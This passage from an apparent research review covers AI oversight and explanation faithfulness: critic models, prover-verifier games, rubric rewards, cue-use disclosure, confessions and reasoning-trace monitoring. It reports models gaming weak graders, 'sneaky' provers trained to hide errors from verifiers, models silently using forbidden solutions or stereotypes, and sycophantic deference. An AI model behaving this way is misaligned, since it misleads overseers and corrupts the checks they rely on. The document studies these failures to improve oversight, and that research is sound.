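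For summaries and a logic puzzle, models were better at detecting flaws than at stating them in critiques, while critiques did better on addition and reading questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, but the gap stayed about the same. The gap is hard to interpret because a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and mark the summary as flawed without having found any flaw to state. A person or program also discarded invalid critiques, which could hide part of the gap.

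### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT to critique computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Because the contractors had inserted the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because raters who didn't know of a particular bug agreed less about which critique was better.

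CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and some did not know the software libraries involved.

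The critic also reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r(\text{critique})+\lambda\times(\text{number of passages criticised}),$$

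where $r$ is the reward model's score. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The researchers do not know which balance would produce the best training data.

In another condition, human reviewers started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as the critic's. They contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's reviews but more than those of people working alone. The reviewers therefore removed some of the critic's false claims, but some reviewers kept false claims they would not have made themselves.

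The critic was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. Some of this difference arises because the critic picked out suspicious answers for review. Persuasive but false critiques could also have contributed, since these answers had no deliberately planted errors to check the critiques against.

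Both studies show that critics help people find flaws, which is good evidence that people's ratings would improve. But neither study trained a model on ratings people gave with a critic's help, so they don't show that such a model would reason better. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could also introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which might make training worse.

### Solutions that a weak checker can verify

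Developers can also train the model solving the problem to make its work easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether they are right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed for two properties in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind trying to fool it.

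The researchers used school arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they first used the answer key to train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to convince the verifier in two roles, set by its prompt. Its solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trained on these solutions, including the earlier attempts to fool it.

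Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the same problem and role. The reward that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The table applies it to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Relative verifier score $V'$ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
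|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a fairly convincing wrong solution is penalised less than an unconvincing correct one. This violates an assumption of the researchers' theorem, that every solution that fits the role receives a higher reward than every solution that does not. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspect that under this reward the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors.

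To see whether people could check the solutions, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times, and its text later became mostly unintelligible. The contractors judged this prover's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the ones it wrote before training, especially on problems it could not reliably solve.

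With the game, the contractors became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, they could judge the prover's solutions about as well as the ones it wrote before training, and the prover had become much more accurate. In the study by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, training made wrong outputs harder for people to recognise. The game-trained prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to follow, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the game improved clarity.

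Training against a small model did help people, which is encouraging. The prover has to explain more to a weak verifier than to the strong one used in the SR measure, which can fill gaps by itself. But the verifier must be neither too weak nor too strong. The game behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were equally large, the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

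This game ultimately relies on an answer key to check the verifier, so the method does not directly apply where nobody knows the right answer. It also produces a prover that gets better at hiding errors. In a pilot study, people were worse at judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds. This is weak evidence, because only ten people took part and they always saw solutions from earlier rounds first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the result.

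Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. On school arithmetic, the solver got 57.0% of the answers right and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained with their version of the original game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover may also have scored lower because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

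Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is a much weaker requirement than giving the reasons that produced the answer, because the translator could find a clean derivation that the solver never used. Such a derivation would help a reader check the answer, but could mislead one who wants to know how the solver reached it.

### A second check for the critic

An answer key is of little use for grading a proof, because the conclusion is known in advance and the grader needs to check the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and judge them.

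They began with a verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to summarise any problems it found and predict this score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that its response had the required format. This reward has a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score and justify it with a flaw that did not exist. Like the baker's solution, such a verdict is right for the wrong reasons.

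Shao and colleagues therefore had experts judge the verifier's analyses, and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict these judgements. It checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis with a meta-verification score of 0 gets no reward, even if its verdict is right. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verdicts stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, so part of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

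The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both the proof $Y$ and the model's assessment of it, $Z$:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times\big(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\times R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

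Here $R_Y=s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is now the score the model gives its own proof. The following cases assume the format is correct.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Meta-verification score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

The model earns more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the most for fixing it, but the reward does not encourage calibrated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If the quality of its analysis is the same in either case, it maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1. With the reward based on the Brier score, it would do best by stating 60%.

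Both scores in this reward also come from trained graders, so the model learns to predict the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, the model earns the full reward by calling the proof perfect. If it reports the flaw and gives the proof 0.5, it earns at most 0.88. The reward was meant to encourage honesty, but it discourages the model from reporting flaws that the verifier misses.

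As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, the researchers generated many independent analyses and had the meta-verifier check each reported flaw several times. They gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

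Repeated grading gives little protection against a flaw that the grader keeps overlooking, as with the repeated judging of traces by Wen, Liu and colleagues. Here the flaw also affects later training, because the next round uses the flawed proof as an example of a correct one.

As an outside check, experts graded the final proofs for three competitions. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, produced 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the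 real flaws in its own proofs.

These results are good evidence that a trained verifier can judge difficult proofs well enough to guide a search. They do not show how much each part of the training contributed, since the search also used a lot of computation. DeepSeek's comparison of its model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier, which it had also used to train the model.

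### Rubrics as rewards outside mathematics

There is no proof or answer key for a question such as "My father fainted this morning. What should we do?" Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular question. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations. For RubricHub, a large training collection, a model generated rubrics from reference answers. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted average. For a rubric with $K$ criteria, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines this average as

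$$R=\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_Ks_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the fainting question might give 5 points for advising urgent care if there is chest pain, 3 for asking about medicines, and 2 for explaining common causes. A response that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7. If it also contains a false statement about blood pressure, it still scores 0.7, because no criterion covers that statement.

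In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using rubric-based rewards from either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grading against the same rubrics. The stronger grader agreed with this panel on about 92% of criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

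With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly received credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65%. Some of this rise may have occurred because real improvements became rarer, so the grader's mistakes made up more of the new credit. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

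Both graders wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required statement, or was on topic but did not make the required point. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked early under the weak grader and then lost a quarter of its gain, but it kept rising under the strong grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In every run, their closeness peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it, unlike the weak grader's reward, to decide when to stop training.

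A better grader does not help when the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with the strong grader, a panel of models preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response for 78.4% when judging without it.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
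| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The researchers sorted the rubric criteria by what they reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that required checking whether a statement was true, or penalised unwanted content, carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The model's responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

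This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting. The judges who worked without the rubric were also language models and may have preferred short answers more than patients or doctors would. The rise in HealthBench scores isn't conclusive either, because about three quarters of the weight in that test is also given for what an answer includes.

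Researchers have proposed several ways to fix weaknesses in training rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. This may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't supply a penalty the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors and explicitly scores whether claims are supported. To measure reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training grader with a stronger model from another family. This comparison will miss any error the two graders share, so people who know the subject still need to check some responses.

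## How does rewarding an explanation change the reasons a model gives?

When a developer rewards a model's explanations as well as its answers, the model can get a higher reward either by reasoning the way the developer wants or by reasoning as before and describing it differently. A grader that sees only the text can't tell which has happened. It can check the explanation for errors, but an explanation without errors may still not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

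### Why an omission earns more

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied prompts that contain useful information and an instruction not to use it. A typical reward model gives right answers high scores and takes points off if a response mentions breaking the instruction, but it can't penalize a breach that the response leaves out.

Suppose a model earns 2 points for a right answer and loses 1.5 for admitting that it used forbidden information. It solves 55% of problems without that information and 95% with it.

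| What the model does | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 55% | 1.1 |
| Uses the information and says so | 95% | 0.4 |
| Uses the information and doesn't say so | 95% | 1.9 |

The penalty was meant to stop the model from using the information, but it only lowers the reward when the model admits using it. Without the penalty, the reward in both of the last two rows would be 1.9, so the model would lose no reward by being open.

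Researchers tested a public reward model on 200 problems with a solution included in the prompt. A large language model wrote three responses to each problem: a wrong answer, a right answer that acknowledged using the solution, and a right answer that did not mention it. When the prompt gave no instruction about the solution, the reward model scored both right answers highly. When the prompt forbade using the solution, the reward model gave a lower score to the answer that acknowledged using it but still scored the one that did not mention it highly.

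### A worked solution and a stereotype

Ferreira and colleagues tested the consequences in two settings. In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem, and the prompt includes the solution along with the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In BiasQA, the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun in a sentence about someone with a particular profession, such as a toolmaker, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. A second version of each prompt removes the cue by replacing the correct solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with "person".

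They first applied best-of-16 selection to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Another language model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the cue.

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers, solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: right answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: explanations that acknowledge the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
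| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: explanations that acknowledge a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The model was already using the solution without saying so before the reward model was involved. Selection then made the omission more common in BiasQA, where stereotyped answers rose by 15.7 percentage points and acknowledgements by only 7.0. Stereotyped answers hardly rose when the profession was missing, so the increase depended on the cue. However, the judge was less reliable in BiasQA, agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 79% of a sample, compared with 95% in Math Book.

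The Math Book result is harder to interpret. Selection raised accuracy more when the prompt lacked the solution than when it included it, so the gap between the two shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing better answers in general, not from the forbidden solution. But the gap also has less room to grow as accuracy with the solution approaches 100%. Including the solution eliminated 43% of mistakes before selection and 70% afterwards.

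The researchers also measured this more directly by comparing individual pairs of responses. They called an explanation unfaithful if it did not acknowledge the cue and the answer was right (or stereotyped) only when the cue was present. In both settings, the share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily with the number of candidates.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers sampled ten responses to each training prompt and used the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest as pairs for DPO. They did this with two reward models in two settings, and evaluated both the model's single most likely response and the majority answer among 16, which gave eight comparisons. In seven of them, the answers depended more on the cue after training, while acknowledgements of the cue rose by less or fell. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations.

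| Model | Math Book, one response | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, one response | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| DPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO with the 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Most of the unfaithful explanations were already present before DPO, which increased their rate by at most 11 points. With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations became slightly less common in BiasQA, so the effect depends on what a particular reward model scores highly.

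The percentages are probably too high. Before DPO, 24.8% of the single responses in Math Book counted as unfaithful, but adding the solution to the prompt raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. So on at least 6.7% of the problems, adding the solution turned a right answer into a wrong one, which copying the solution can't explain. These answers seem to have changed just because the prompt did, and some of the changes from wrong to right presumably happened for the same reason.

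### Telling the reward model what the cue did

The researchers address this by giving the reward model the information it lacks, which is whether the cue changed the answer. They run the model again without the cue. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK," before the reward model scores it.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was right (or stereotyped) and the answer without the cue was not. With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, this version closed 41% of the gap between the two prompts in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% when the sentence was added after every change of answer. The stricter version works better because it ignores many accidental changes, but it requires the developer to know the right answer or the stereotype.

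With DPO, the remedy produced fewer unfaithful explanations than the ordinary reward in 14 of 16 comparisons. With the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations among single responses in BiasQA fell from 20.8% to 12.3% with the stricter version and to 10.7% with the other. In Math Book, the stricter version reduced the share from 27.2% to 23.6%, while the other version slightly increased it. When the researchers added the sentence to every response before best-of-16 selection, the gap barely changed, so the benefit came from marking the right responses, not from the wording.

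This remedy discourages the model from using the cue more than it encourages the model to disclose that it did. The researchers add the sentence whether or not the explanation already acknowledged the cue, so a response that relied on the cue loses points either way. In the best-of-16 tests with the stricter version, the share of explanations that acknowledged the cue stayed almost the same, at 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA. This is a good result for a developer who wants the model to obey the instruction, but less useful for one who wants to learn what influenced an answer. The developer must also already know which cue to remove.

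### Rewarding a trace that predicts the answer

Another approach is to reward an explanation for matching the model's behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with a second model, the simulator. It reads a question $x$ that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, together with the first model's trace $t$ and answer $y$. It then predicts what the first model would answer to $x'$, the same question without the cue. If the actual answer to $x'$ is $y'$ and the simulator's prediction is $g$, the trace counts as faithful when

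$$g(x,t,y,x')=y'.$$

Suppose the model answers C because of the professor but would otherwise answer B. A trace that says so lets the simulator predict B for the case without the professor. If the model would have answered C anyway, a trace that credits the professor misleads the simulator, so false admissions also fail the test. The test does not measure whether the model should defer to professors.

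When a trace fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the cue's influence and passes. Training then makes the passing traces more likely and the failing ones less likely. In one test question, a woman ate a doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and the user suggests this was no big deal. After training, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b first argued that eating it was inconsiderate. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

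On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor reading the traces recognised 12% of the answers that a cue changed before the model was trained. After training, it recognised 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other answers. A monitor that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the new information came from the traces. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions by 1–2 points, which Hase and Potts think they could avoid by also rewarding right answers.

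Prompting worked much less well than training. The researchers tried several prompts asking Qwen3-235B, another large open-weight model, for faithful reasoning, including one that described the test it had to pass. They measured success by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the monitor caught and the share of other answers it cleared. Training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt.

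Rewriting also shortened training to two hours, while ordinary reinforcement learning took more than ten to reach a score of 78%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward an open admission only after the model happens to write one. The result is limited, though, because training on rewritten traces teaches the model to report a cue's influence in its trace but doesn't test whether the other reasons there affected the answer.

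### How far the training carries over

Developers can't train on every influence a model might leave out of its explanation, so the value of such training depends on whether it works for new ones. Hase and Potts trained models on six cues and tested them on six others. On the new cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35% to 61%.

Training helped much less with cues against an answer, such as a fake programming comment that marked an option as incorrect. Training on these cues raised the score only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues in favour of an answer raised it from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts point to older evidence that language models handle negation badly.

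Training models on more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, made the simulator's predictions only about 2 points more accurate. On two of the four question sets, this gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces. Training on cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa. A model that has learned to mention a professor's opinion has therefore not necessarily learned to describe its reasoning.

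Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found similar limits with a simpler reward. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion when the answer changes, or leaves it out when the answer stays the same, and 0 otherwise. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that he wants to be helpful. The word "secretly" is then added to the text. The explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now says that Jordan wants to take credit, but not if its answer stays the same.

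A model can score well on this per-example reward without ever mentioning the inserted words. If the words changed only one answer in ten, a model that never mentioned them would average 0.9. The researchers therefore judge success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset, which is zero for a model that always or never mentions the insertion. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6.

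In two models with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to as much as 0.691 on question sets not used in training. But training on random words transferred only weakly to phrases expressing a user's opinion, and in just one of the models. Training on opinions did not transfer to random words.

Cheah and colleagues also tested whether models could identify an influence separately from whether they mentioned it in an explanation. They trained models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer, and the correlation between these predictions and the truth rose above 0.66. But the same models still often failed to mention the influences they could identify when explaining their answers. Reinforcement learning taught them both to identify influences and to mention them. A model's failure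 to mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that it was unable to do so.

Somewhat better transfer appeared in a narrower task. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had models classify short texts and name the word that mattered most. To create training examples, they hid each word $w$ of a text $x$ in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$ fell:

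$$I(w)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\text{ without }w).$$

The word with the largest fall became the model explanation, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early." In other versions of the task, the model had to blank out the decisive word, or replace it so that the classification would change. An explanation passed if the suggested edit changed the model's answer.

The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two model sizes, three tasks and these three kinds of explanation, and fell in the other three. For example, when the larger model classified the mood of short messages, the rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing one. Training the models only on correct classifications brought little or no improvement. Doi and colleagues also report that training on one kind of explanation helped with the others, and that they saw signs of improvement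 on new tasks and on explanations of several words.

Most explanations still failed the test, partly because of a limitation in the test itself. Even the words the researchers had picked by measurement changed the answer only 30–34% of the time, because many texts contain several words that support the same answer. If someone writes that a film was dull, slow and badly acted, removing "dull" will not make the review positive, even if "dull" mattered most. The words the trained models gave came fairly close to this 30–34% limit.

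### Changing the description or the behaviour

If a model's account of itself doesn't match what it does, training can correct either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tried both. The method compares the model's general description of its behaviour with its separately written response to a particular request. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes, but it complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

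They first tested the method on imaginary coins, for which the right description is a number. The model had learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half of the coins, no one had told it what that chance was. The researchers rewarded it for stating a probability $q$ that fitted its own sequences, using the score

$$h\log q+(n-h)\log(1-q)$$

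for $h$ heads in $n$ flips. The score is highest when $q=h/n$. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating 70% earns −61, stating 50% earns −69 and stating 90% earns −76.

Pres and colleagues measured the fit between stated and actual frequencies by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and can be negative for poor estimates. On coins held out of this training, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a model trained on the true probabilities of the other coins. The model could therefore learn to report a pattern in its own behaviour without anyone supplying the right description.

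Here the researchers trained only the descriptions. If the reward could also have changed the flips, the model could have earned the maximum score by always producing heads and stating a 100% chance of heads. Its description would have been accurate, but its flips would no longer have had the biases it was supposed to imitate. Agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour is therefore not enough if training can simplify both.

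For requests that raise safety concerns, the descriptions were rules about what the model would and would not write. When Pres and colleagues trained the rules to fit the behaviour, another model using them to predict refusals improved from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour to fit the rules, the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a large increase in refusals of harmless ones. During training, the same language model judged whether its responses followed its rules, so it could have learned to exploit errors in its own judgments. The other model's improved predictions are some evidence against this.

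A rule that predicts refusals helps users know what to expect, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular request. An accurate rule might be that the model refuses whenever a prompt contains the word "bomb". That rule would be useful to an auditor even though it describes a poor policy.

### Paying for an admission separately

In Math Book, an admission lowered the score of the answer it came with. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental way to avoid this. After answering, the model is told to write a report called a confession, in which it lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did so, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the answer's reward.

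With the invented scores from before, a model that uses the forbidden solution without saying so still gets 2 points for a right answer. If an honest confession earns another point, a model that admits the breach afterwards gets 3. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the culprit can report himself and keep the proceeds. They hypothesize that such training will make confessions as honest as possible.

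OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, in this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of its responses, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, and if it broke them in a fifth, it failed to confess to 22%. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

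In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit it in its answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the grader will accept.

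That is plausible when an answer contains evidence of the violation, as the miscounted letter did. It is less convincing when a model looks at a forbidden solution and then writes a derivation that shows no sign of it, because the grader would have to score a false claim of compliance the same as a true one. The model's honesty would then depend on habits it had learned from cases where the grader could tell whether the claim was true. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computation and data, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

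Confessions are also narrower than explanations. In a confession, the model reports whether it broke an instruction, but it can follow every instruction and still give the wrong reasons for recommending a product.

### Influences that appear only in the trace

Young's keyword counts showed that reasoning models mention cues far more often in their traces than in their final answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined how often a single response mentions the cue in its trace but not in its final answer. Young searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where one of twelve open-weight models had chosen the wrong answer a cue suggested.

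| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the cue only in its trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. gpt-oss-120b mentioned the cue in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

The large share of cases with a mention only in the trace mainly reflects how seldom answers mention cues at all, and doesn't show that models selectively hide them. In the models with the highest shares, the answer was typically a single letter. If mentions in the trace and in the answer were unrelated, the overall rates would predict 6,194 cases with a mention only in the trace, slightly more than the 5,820 that Young found. The search also counted common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which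 can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens.

In one of the more troubling cases that Young read closely, a cue suggested that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on a catheter. DeepSeek R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported another option. But the model chose the suggested option and explained in its answer that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, a reason that never appeared in the trace. Readers would think this answer gave them the model's reasons, whereas they would know that a bare letter didn't.

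Young hypothesises that training on outcomes is responsible. Most of these models learned to reason by being rewarded for right answers, which encourages them to use any helpful information in the trace but doesn't require the answer to mention it. However, a checker that compares only the final letter with an answer key doesn't penalise mentioning the cue either, so it would allow omissions without favouring them. To favour omissions, something in training has to make answers that don't mention the cue score better, such as a preference for short answers or a reward model that gives lower scores to admitted rule-breaking.

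The differences between cues only partly fit the second possibility. When the cue offered a stolen answer key, it appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases, compared with 38.7% when the cue was a professor's opinion. We would expect this difference if training discourages embarrassing admissions. But the figure was highest, at 72.2%, for cues that appealed to consistency with earlier answers, which there is little reason to find embarrassing. The differences between models suggest that training recipes or answer styles matter, but the models also differ in size and design, and Young tested only finished models.

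The DPO experiments by Ferreira and colleagues are better evidence of cause because they compare the same model before and after training. They show that a reward model can make a model more likely to use a cue without acknowledging it. But the models in these experiments wrote a single text that served as both reasoning and explanation, so the experiments can't show how a gap between a model's reasoning trace and its answer develops. To study that, researchers would have to give the same cues to one reasoning model after each stage of its training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy.

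## Should developers grade a model's private reasoning?

Young compared traces with answers and found that models often mention an influence in the trace but leave it out of the answer. A developer looking for misbehaviour therefore has good reason to read the trace. It is less clear that a grader should read it during training, because rewarding a model for its trace may teach it to reason better or only teach it what the grader likes to see.

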